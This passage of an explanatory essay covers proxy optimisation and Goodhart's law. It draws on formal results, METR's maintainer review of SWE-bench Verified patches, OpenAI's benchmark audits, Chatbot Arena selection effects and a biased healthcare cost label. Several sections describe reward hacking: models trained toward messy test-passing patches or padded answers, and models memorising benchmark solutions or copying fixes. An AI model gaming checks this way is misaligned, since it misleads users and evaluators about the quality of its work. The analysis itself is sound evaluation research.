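Wang and Huang prove that such a model never puts more effort into an omitted quality than would be ideal, and in general puts in less. They call the resulting distortion reward hacking, and conclude that it is a structural feature of finite evaluation, not a bug that developers can fix. But they compare the model with an ideal allocation of effort, not with the model before training, so a model can be distorted in their sense and still have improved greatly. For example, an engineer who goes from two hours on bugs to seven overshoots the ideal of five, but still raises the value from 4.24 to 4.38.

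They also argue that the problem grows as models gain tools. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, ten tools give at least 55 qualities and 20 tools give at least 210, so doubling the evaluation budget along with the number of tools would still cover a smaller share of the qualities. This count treats every interaction as equally important, but a few may account for most of the risk. Evaluators who know which ones matter could check a shrinking share of the qualities and still cover most of what their users care about.

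### A theorem about incomplete objectives

In the economic model, the worker's preferences limit the damage. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers an optimiser whose only preference is for a higher proxy score. The world in the paper's model has several attributes, all of which a person values. Resources are limited, so past some point, increasing one attribute means reducing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person gives an AI system a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the system changes the world to make the proxy as high as possible.

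Their first result is that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. To see why, suppose the process has settled while some omitted attribute is still above its floor. The robot could lower that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy, so the process hadn't reached its highest point. The same thing happens to the engineer's documentation at ten hours.

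Driving the omitted qualities to their minimum needn't be a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content and whose goal gives equal weight to advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of its community. The squares of the four scores can add up to no more than 100, so the best possible result is 5 on each, for a total of 20. Suppose the site starts with 3 on revenue and engagement and 6 on diversity and well-being, for a total of 18, and that no score can go below zero. If its proxy is revenue plus engagement, it finishes with about 7.1 on each of those and zero on the other two. The total falls to 14.1, a clear but limited loss.

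Their main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, illustrates it with a world that has two attributes, happiness x and beauty y, and a value of x + y. Resources limit the two so that 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20. However much beauty the robot sacrifices, x can't go above about 4.32, because 2 to that power is already 20, but y can keep falling to whatever minimum the world allows. If the proxy is happiness alone and beauty can fall to −10, the world ends with a value of about −5.7. If beauty can fall to −100, the value is about −95.7.

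The general argument has the same shape:

1. Pick any level of value, however low, and consider only the states of the world that the resources allow and that are at least that good.
2. Assume that these states form a compact set. Roughly, this means that anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction will eventually reach something either impossible or worse than the chosen level.
3. A compact set must contain a state with the highest proxy score. Start from that state, lower an omitted attribute and use the resources to raise a measured one. If the floor is low enough to allow this, the new state has a higher proxy score than any state in the set.
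4. A robot that pushes the proxy to its limit will therefore end up outside the set, in states worse than the chosen level.

Since the argument works for any level, the person can end up arbitrarily badly off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the compactness assumption is also necessary, because without it somebody could construct a proxy that the robot maximises without keeping value low. Diminishing returns are the typical reason the assumption holds. If each further unit of an attribute adds less and less value for the resources it uses, then the set is compact under some technical conditions.

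The harm also depends on each of the other assumptions. If an omitted attribute doesn't use the resources that the measured ones need, the robot has no reason to reduce it. For example, this mechanism doesn't threaten readable code if it takes no longer to write than unreadable code. The robot must also always prefer a higher proxy score. A vendor who only has to reach the software company's threshold of 60% has no reason to sacrifice readability to score 61%. If the robot stops early, it may stop while value is still rising, like an engineer who stops at five hours. If the floors are high, as on the website, the robot can do only limited harm.

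Neth gives an example in which compactness fails and the proxy is harmless. Resources limit x + y to at most 5, the value is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Each added unit of y displaces a unit of x but is always worth twice as much, so value rises with the proxy until x reaches its minimum.

### Does the theorem explain ordinary failures?

Neth accepts the mathematics but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for explaining why proxies go wrong, partly because it's too weak. The theorem describes what would happen if the floors were low enough, and in the real world they may not be. Suppose that in the happiness example neither attribute can fall below zero. If the world starts with 2 of each, maximising happiness raises the value from 4 to about 4.25, so optimising the proxy makes things slightly better even though compactness holds. If the world starts with 3 of each, the same optimisation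 lowers the value from 6 to about 4.25.

The condition is also too strong, because it excludes any measure of value with a lower limit. Neth takes the same example and rescales value to run from 0 to 1, keeping the ranking of states the same. The robot behaves as before and ends in the same poor state, but the theorem no longer applies. The proxy's failure therefore can't be due to a condition that depends on the choice of scale.

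Neth proposes two replacement conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every best possible state has at least one omitted attribute above its floor. Maximising the proxy drives every omitted attribute to its floor, so it can't reach any of those states. Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is now above its floor and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing.

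Both conditions hold for the engineer who starts with two hours on bugs. The best week includes five hours of documentation, and no week without documentation is worth more than 3.16, which is less than the 4.24 at the start. Now suppose that the engineer began by spending one hour on each task and wasting the other eight. A metric that pushed all ten hours into bugs would raise the value from 2 to 3.16, because it would put the wasted hours to use. In this case Minimal Balance still holds, but Actual Balance doesn't.

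The distinction also helps in deciding whether to pay for a better measure. Neth defines the ideal proxy loss as the value of the best possible state minus the value of the state the proxy leads to, which for the engineer is 4.47 − 3.16 = 1.31. The company should pay to measure documentation properly if doing so would cost less than 1.31 in the same units. The actual proxy loss, which compares the result with the starting point, is 1.08.

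Neth's conditions are easier to apply than compactness, but they leave most of the question to be answered case by case. If the proxy drives an omitted attribute to its floor, and any state with the attribute at its floor is worse than the present, then optimising the proxy eventually makes things worse than they are now. The second claim is the harder one to establish. It's very plausible for the security of banking software and much less so for the neatness of its code comments. The results also concern where optimisation ends up, and Neth acknowledges that they can't be used to predict how soon value will start to fall. Researchers have found curves with the same rise and fall outside toy examples, when training language models against simplified reward signals.

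### Picking the best scorer

Selecting candidates by a metric has a separate statistical effect. It occurs even if nobody shifts effort or games the metric, and it doesn't change the candidates themselves.

Suppose a company tests 100 AI models whose metric scores and true worth to the company follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.6. On average, the top scorer will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on the metric. Its expected worth is 0.6 times that, or 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The score overstates the model's worth because the company has selected partly for merit and partly for whatever else raised the score. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the effects known as Goodhart's law, since no inexact metric can avoid it.

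The company still benefits from using the metric. A model picked at random would have an expected worth of zero on this scale, and choosing with perfect knowledge would raise that only to 2.5. Testing more models also helps, although the gap between score and worth keeps growing.

That depends on very large errors being sufficiently rare. Suppose instead that one model in a thousand triggers a fault in the automated grader that gives it an unbeatable score, and that these models are of average quality. The table shows the expected worth of the top scorer with and without the fault.

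| Models tested | Metric score of the best | Expected worth, no fault | Expected worth, with fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

A rare error can be harmless in a small search but ruinous in a large one. The company will probably not encounter the fault among 100 candidates, but with 10,000 it will almost certainly pick a faulty winner, and all its testing will achieve nothing.

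*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyses the general case, treating the metric as the goal plus an error and examining what happens to the goal as the threshold on the metric rises. When goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the expected goal rises without limit, while the correlation between goal and metric among the remaining candidates falls to zero. The paper calls this case benign. In the example with a correlation of 0.6, the correlation is only about 0.29 among the top tenth of scorers and 0.23 among the top hundredth. Someone who looked only at leading models could easily conclude that the metric was nearly worthless, even though it had separated them well from the rest.

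Optimising a metric becomes less reliable when its error has a heavy tail, which means that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. A very high score is then more likely to come from a huge error than from great merit. According to the summary of earlier work in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation remains useful when the goal has the heavier tail, and becomes useless or even harmful as the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a harmful case in which large errors tend to go with low values of the goal, so stronger selection drives the expected goal towards its minimum. In their construction, the goal falls faster when the error's tail is somewhat lighter, contrary to what the earlier results might suggest. The effect of optimisation therefore depends on how errors relate to the goal as well as on how large they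 are.

These results are hard to apply because people who rely on a proxy usually can't observe its error. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in real applications. Until such a study has been done for a given metric, its good record in small searches is weak evidence about large ones.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant classify failures by what breaks the link between metric and goal. The regressional variant is the selection effect just described, as when a company buys the highest-scoring of 100 models and finds it less impressive in use.

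In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes the metric into a range where its old relationship with quality no longer holds. Longer answers may well be more thorough within the ordinary range, but a model that training has pushed towards ever longer answers will pad them. Wang and Huang give this padding as an example of what happens when evaluation scores rise with length but users want concise answers.

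The causal variant occurs when someone changes the metric through an action that doesn't affect the goal. For example, a developer might train a model to produce the answer format that a test expects. The score rises because the grader can now read more of the answers, but the training hasn't added to the model's knowledge. An honest developer can make this mistake by misunderstanding why good models score well.

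The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own aims. A vendor that learns which 400 bugs the software company tests with can tune its assistant to those bugs and use the resulting score to sell it. The vendor may exploit any of the other variants to do this, so the categories overlap.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies of language-model evaluation and safety, warns against diagnosing a variant from its symptoms. Each variant is a claim about a mechanism and needs evidence of that mechanism. A disappointing assistant with a high pass rate could fit any of the four variants. If the software company tests it on 400 new bugs and the pass rate collapses, the original score was partly due to luck or tuning. If the pass rate holds up and engineers still reject the patches, the problem is in what the tests omit, and more testing of the same kind won't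 reveal it.

### When optimising a proxy still helps

Optimising a proxy can help when it measures the quality most in need of improvement. When the engineer spends two hours on bugs and eight on documentation, another hour on bugs is worth about twice as much as another hour on documentation, so a metric that counts only bugs pushes the engineer in the right direction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if the proxy includes the attributes that currently yield the most value for the resources they use, a small enough improvement in the proxy also improves the true goal. Their proof assumes that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces omitted attributes only to raise measured ones, because a robot that might wreck something for a negligible gain isn't safe to run even briefly.

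Optimisation is also safer when it can't reduce the qualities the metric omits. If the engineer must still spend eight hours on documentation and do it as well as before, the metric can rise only through better ways of fixing bugs, so any rise is a real gain. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, holding every omitted attribute constant removes the problem. This is harder in practice, because someone has to know what the omitted attributes are and notice when they change. People who care about the unmeasured work may protect it without supervision, which is one reason the same metric can work well in one team and badly in another.

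If optimisation continues for longer, the proxy has to change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can reach the best possible state by repeatedly giving the robot a new proxy, built from the attributes whose further improvement is currently worth the most and the least, while holding the others fixed. Neth objects that this requires the person to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters at every stage; someone who could do that would have little need for a proxy.

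Neth prefers a less demanding rule: stop when results on the true goal start to get worse, then look for a better proxy. This doesn't guarantee the best outcome, or even any improvement, but it requires only a sense of whether things are getting better or worse. Even that can be hard to get, because the effects may be slow and other events may hide them. In the engineer's case the value begins to fall after five hours, but the company may not find out until a new employee tries to change the code a year later and can't work out what it does.

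## Benchmark scores compared with expert review

The software company could find out much sooner what its tests miss by asking experienced engineers to read the patches that pass. In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a study that did this for SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. The reviewers rejected many patches that had passed every test, including some that didn't properly fix the bug.

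### How SWE-bench Verified scores a patch

The benchmark's 500 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. Anyone can report a problem or propose a patch, and developers called maintainers decide which patches to merge into the project's code. Each task is a reported problem that somebody has already fixed. A model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own patch.

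OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that an automated grader then runs two sets of tests that the model cannot read, and accepts a patch only if it passes both. The first set fails on the old code and passes with the human fix, so a patch that passes these tests has probably fixed the problem. The second set passes both before and after the human fix, so a failure suggests that the patch has broken something else.

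OpenAI helped create the Verified set because the original SWE-bench often failed good patches. In one task, a user had complained that scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignored one of its settings. To pass, a patch had to display a warning in the exact words developers had chosen in a discussion the model couldn't read. OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 tasks, three to a task, and dropped any task in which one of them found a serious flaw, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. The best score for OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one.

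The developers mainly checked whether a task's description was too vague and whether its tests would reject valid solutions. They could also note that tests were easy to game, but the screening mostly checked that the benchmark was fair to models and was less suited to finding tests that let bad patches through.

Even thorough tests only check what code does when it runs. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a task in which a model had to send all of a program's warnings through one new function. For warnings several lines long, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and wrote the others directly to the old destination. The program's output is the same either way. But if somebody later changes the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of each of these warnings will go there. A maintainer who reads the patch can spot this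 problem, which a test of the current output can't detect.

### What maintainers accepted

METR recruited four maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 of the 500 tasks, written by OpenAI's GPT-5 and four versions of Anthropic's Claude. Of these, 265 had passed the automated grader. The maintainers reviewed the other 31 as a check, but for its main results METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the grader.

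The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, the website they normally use for this. They either accepted a patch or requested changes and gave their main reason. METR told them to overlook missing tests, which helped the models because METR hadn't set them up to write any. The maintainers didn't have the automatic checks that usually run on a new patch, but they knew the patches had passed a grader.

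METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch, which matters because reviewers may treat AI-written code differently. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked developers how willing they would be to accept changes that had passed automated checks without asking for an explanation of them. For changes that reorganise code, 146 respondents were less willing when AI had generated the change, and 21 were more willing. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, respondents said they were more likely to withhold approval from AI-written changes when unsure. People don't always act as they say they would, but the answers suggest that maintainers who knew the source might have been harsher. METR's blinding was imperfect because a maintainer might recognise an old human patch or a model's habits.

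To find out how strict the maintainers were, METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 32 (68%). Most of the rejected patches probably needed little work, because the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to acceptable.

METR divided each model's acceptance rate by a baseline of 68%. If maintainers accept a model's patches for 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%.

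This adjustment assumes that the maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they instead accept 68% of good patches and 10% of bad ones, their overall acceptance rate is 0.68g + 0.10(1 − g), where g is the share of patches that are good. That rate equals 34% when g is about 41%, so an adjusted score of 50% would be too high. However, if the maintainers accepted some human patches because they recognised them, the baseline is too high and the adjusted scores are too low.

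Averaged over the five models, the test score was 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' adjusted score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. If p is the percentage of tasks on which the models passed the tests and m is the percentage for which the maintainers accepted patches, before adjustment, then p − m = 34.9 and p − m/0.68 = 24.2. Solving these equations gives a pass rate of about 58% and an acceptance rate of about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. If the software company's engineers were equally strict and its assistant resembled these models, the engineers would accept about 100 of the 260 patches that passed.

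The standard error understates the uncertainty, because METR's calculation treats the baseline as exact although it comes from only 47 patches. The gap would be about 16 points if the true baseline were 55%, and about 29 if it were 80%. Other maintainers might also have been stricter or more lenient than these four. The tests gave higher scores than the maintainers did on all three projects, by 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so the differences could be due to the reviewers or to the projects.

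### Why patches failed review

Some rejected patches had poor code quality, usually because the code was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't properly fix the reported problem, which the tests were supposed to catch. The gap therefore comes partly from qualities the benchmark never covered and partly from mistakes in measuring what it did cover.

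The reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found that more of its passing patches didn't work properly. Claude 4 Opus gained little in acceptance over 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were less serious because the maintainers objected only to code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models, and a buyer comparing pass rates would not have known this.

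METR checked whether the maintainers were rejecting nearly finished work over small details. It counted a patch as a success if the maintainers considered it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. After the same kind of adjustment, the models' scores were still only about half of their test scores.

The evidence that the gap is widening over time is weaker. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5, so the true difference could be close to zero. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn alone, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores. Five models are too few to settle the question.

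METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems, and doesn't claim that models are incapable of writing patches that maintainers would accept. The models had one attempt at each task, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. The study therefore estimates how often a maintainer could merge a model's first attempt unchanged. It doesn't measure how often a maintainer and a model could reach a good patch together, or how much time the first attempt would save.

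A score also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 scored between 2.7% and 28.3% on a smaller version of SWE-bench depending on the scaffold. METR took its patches from runs that the research group Epoch AI did before upgrading its scaffold in February 2026. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the upgrade improved scores significantly. The newest model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, is also well behind the best models of late 2026.

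METR's *Research Update* from August 2025, an earlier and much smaller study, gives some idea of how much work a rejected patch needs. It used 18 tasks from METR's trial of how AI affects developers' speed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of its attempts. METR's staff read 15 of its patches and judged that none was ready to merge, although four had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't correctly implement the main function.

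The staff estimated that the four patches would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix, while the original developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per task. A patch that isn't ready to merge may therefore still be useful, although METR describes the estimates as very rough. The result looks harsher than the later study's partly because the staff counted missing tests as a failure and the tasks were larger. The human patches averaged over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. The staff also knew that a model had written the patches they were reviewing.

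### Tests that reject good patches

Benchmark scores can also be wrong in the opposite direction. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and the audit found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 tasks (59.4%).

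In 49 of the tasks, the tests required details that a good solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentioned, so a patch that solved the problem with a differently named function failed immediately. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The human patch behind one of these tasks fixed three problems, and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.

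The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark because OpenAI picked tasks that a model often failed. The 82 tasks make up about 16% of the full 500. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%. When METR's maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests, they found valid patches for only one of 27 tasks, though METR hadn't chosen the patches at random.

These errors could account for part of METR's gap, because METR counted every patch that failed the tests as a bad one. In the extreme case, the tests would have rejected acceptable patches for 16% of the tasks. The maintainers' adjusted score would rise by about 16 points, and the gap would shrink to about 8. METR's own check suggests a much smaller correction.

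The audit also found contamination, meaning that models had been trained on the tasks or their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had added it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what three models from different companies had memorized. GPT-5.2 reproduced the human fix for one task from a short hint, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave details of another task from little more than its ID number.

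Contamination makes flawed tests more misleading. A capable model that has never encountered `get_annotation` will probably fail that task, while one that has memorised the human patch can pass. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. It stopped reporting the scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

Later in 2026, OpenAI audited that benchmark too. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks for two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, labelling 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, as broken. In the other, five engineers examined each task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated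 that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of them, because the sound tasks are worth only 70 points. Incomplete work could pass some broken tasks, since the engineers said that the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark was tests that checked too little. Some models may also have known the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

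### When errors run both ways

A pass rate equals the share of patches that are good, minus the good ones that overly strict tests reject, plus the bad ones that incomplete tests accept. These errors can cancel out. If tests wrongly reject ten patches out of 100 and wrongly accept ten others, the pass rate is correct even though the tests misjudged 20 patches.

The balance also changes as models improve. Suppose that a benchmark's tests reject 15% of good patches and accept 30% of bad ones.

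| Patches that are good | Good patches that pass | Bad patches that pass | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 24% | 41% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 15% | 57.5% |
| 90% | 76.5% | 3% | 79.5% |

The same tests make the weakest model look twice as good as it is and take more than ten points off the strongest model's score. This shrinks the gap between the strongest and weakest models from a real 70 points to 38.5. A company that knew how much the benchmark overstated last year's model therefore couldn't correct this year's score by subtracting the same amount.

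METR and OpenAI can therefore both be right. They also used different standards for a good patch. OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that reject working code, while METR's maintainers decided whether they would merge the patch. A patch can work and still be unacceptable to every maintainer, so fixing every flaw OpenAI found would leave part of the gap METR found.

FrontierCode, the benchmark that includes the logging task, is designed to address both kinds of error. It comes from Cognition, which makes an AI coding agent. More than 20 maintainers wrote its 150 tasks and listed what they would require before merging a patch. A language model can adapt the tests to fit a patch, so that good work isn't rejected over a function's name. Other checks are meant to catch poor work that passes the tests. They cover code quality, unnecessary changes and whether tests written by the model being evaluated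 fail on the old code, as they should. A patch that misses any essential requirement scores zero.

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the hardest 50 tasks. These scores can't be compared directly with METR's, because Cognition chose difficult tasks and no maintainer read the models' patches. A language model judges whether patches meet some of the requirements, so the scores also depend on how well it applies the maintainers' standards. Cognition claims an 81% improvement in accuracy, but in one place it says this means accepting fewer bad patches than SWE-Bench Pro does, and in another it says this means making fewer errors of both kinds than other leading benchmarks.

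Evidence on more recent models comes from other kinds of work, such as METR's latest evaluations, published in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, models kept improving quickly at tasks with checkable answers but were weaker at tasks that call for judgement. One of the judgement tasks was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the models' designs useful. This shows that expert review still finds weaknesses in newer models. It doesn't show how many of their patches a maintainer would merge, and nobody seems to have repeated METR's blinded study with models from late 2026.

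### Choosing the best of many scores

Human judgement doesn't protect a benchmark from selection. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ordinary users type a prompt, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The Arena turns these votes into ratings, much as chess organisations rate players from the results of their games. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its contests, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%.

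*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from 2 million of these contests. It found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and could then choose which one to release. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competing developer with models on the leaderboard.

Two identical copies of a Cohere model, submitted to test how much luck affects ratings, received 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the highest-rated of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points above its true rating.

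LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, from the leaderboard's organisers, points out that the margins of error of the two copies overlap, so the two ratings are consistent. That is true, but a company that can pick the higher rating still benefits from the noise. LMArena puts the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as users vote on the released model. Singh and colleagues had used a simulation to suggest much larger gains, but LMArena objects that the size of those gains depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions varied. Their paper also gives inconsistent figures for the gains, about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

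LMArena has the stronger argument about luck, provided that enough new votes come in. But the versions a company tests usually differ from each other. When the researchers submitted two different versions of a larger model, they were rated 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Some of that difference may reflect a real preference among Arena voters, which won't fade as more of them vote. LMArena considers testing several versions good because it helps companies find their best model. Whether it is good depends on the goal, because the version that wins the most votes may not be the most accurate if voters prefer confident answers and can't check them.

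The two sides also disagree about fairness. LMArena says that its policy on testing unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may submit as many versions as it can handle. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew about the option. LMArena also says that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The blogger Simon Willison replied that a company can still test dozens of versions and release the one with the highest score. LMArena has since said it would label a released model's score as provisional until the model collects 2,000 new votes if the company had tested more than ten versions at once.

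Frequent testing also gives companies more of the prompts that Arena users write. Singh and colleagues trained models on different amounts of Arena data. Raising its share of the training mix from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. The experiment still shows that a model can improve greatly on one benchmark without becoming much better in general.

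Weaknesses in design and reporting are also common in benchmarks other than coding tests and the Arena. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences for problems with construct validity. Many of the benchmarks were meant to measure abilities, such as reasoning, that have no agreed definition, which makes it hard to tell whether the tasks cover them. Only about 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Such a test on the Arena's figures would have shown no reliable difference between the two identical copies, even though the leaderboard ranked one several places higher.

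## Proxies used as training targets

When developers train a model on a flawed measure, the flaw shapes how the model behaves for everyone who uses it.

### How a label or reward enters training

A model's output depends on its parameters, which are numbers set during training. In supervised learning, developers supply many examples, each with a label, the answer the model should produce. The training program compares the model's output with the label and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error.

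Suppose a model uses a patient's past records, x, to predict a number, y. A common way to train it is to minimise the average of (f(x) − y)², where f(x) is the prediction. A model that did this perfectly would predict the average y among patients with the same records. If y is the cost of next year's care, the formula doesn't include next year's illness, so a patient who falls ill but gets no treatment has the same effect on the model as a healthy patient with the same records and costs.

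Chatbots are also trained with reinforcement learning, which uses rewards instead of labels. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely.

Suppose the vendor trains the coding assistant with a reward of 1 for each patch that passes the tests. The assistant can write tidy patches, which pass 60% of the time, or messy ones, which pass 62% of the time. If it writes a messy patch with probability p, its average reward is 0.60 + 0.02p. Raising p raises the average reward, so training pushes the assistant towards messy patches, even if the software company would prefer readable code with a pass rate two points lower. If both kinds passed equally often, the reward would not push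 p in either direction.

Training therefore doesn't directly optimize for a quality that affects neither the label nor the reward. It may still improve that quality by accident or, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, reduce it. We can't tell which has happened from the reward alone. Ulurmak and Kurban likewise warn that reward signals can improve while the properties they stand for remain uncertain.

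### Medical costs as a label for medical need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to find the patients with the greatest needs, who they assume will benefit most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers were then applying such tools to about 200 million people a year.

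The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims to predict the total cost of the patient's care in the following year. Cost was a reasonable label because insurers already record it, sicker patients cost more on average, and saving money was one of the programmes' aims. The Society of Actuaries had also judged ten leading algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted costs.

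Cost leaves out illness that doesn't lead to spending. Black patients in the study cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All of them had insurance, but poorer patients may struggle to reach a clinic or take time off work. Distrust of doctors, or bias among doctors, may also reduce the care Black patients get. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which Black patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when they were assigned to a Black doctor.

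The researchers obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They compared the scores with the patients' later costs, diagnoses and laboratory results. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their scores reached the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with similar scores.

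The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An audit that compared predictions only with costs would have found almost nothing wrong. Because Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients, an algorithm that predicted costs accurately was bound to understate Black patients' needs.

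Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate how many places in the programme this affected. They replaced white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A better label might not produce the same increase, because the simulation used each patient's actual conditions, which a real algorithm has to predict, and swapped patients in only one direction.

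In a second experiment, the researchers tested the label itself by training three new algorithms in the same way on the same hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table covers the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each algorithm's scores.

| Label | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
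|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The algorithm trained on total costs selected about 3% of the patients, who had 10.5% of the chronic conditions, so cost carried a good deal of information about illness. Switching the label to chronic conditions raised that share by 4.3 percentage points and lowered the selected group's share of costs by 4.4 points. Overall performance changed modestly, but the proportion of Black patients in the group nearly doubled. A developer who compared only the overall figures could easily have treated the labels as interchangeable.

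Doctors did little to correct the error. They received extra information about patients who scored above the 55th percentile and could consider enrolling them. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have produced 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, so the figures don't isolate the doctors' judgement.

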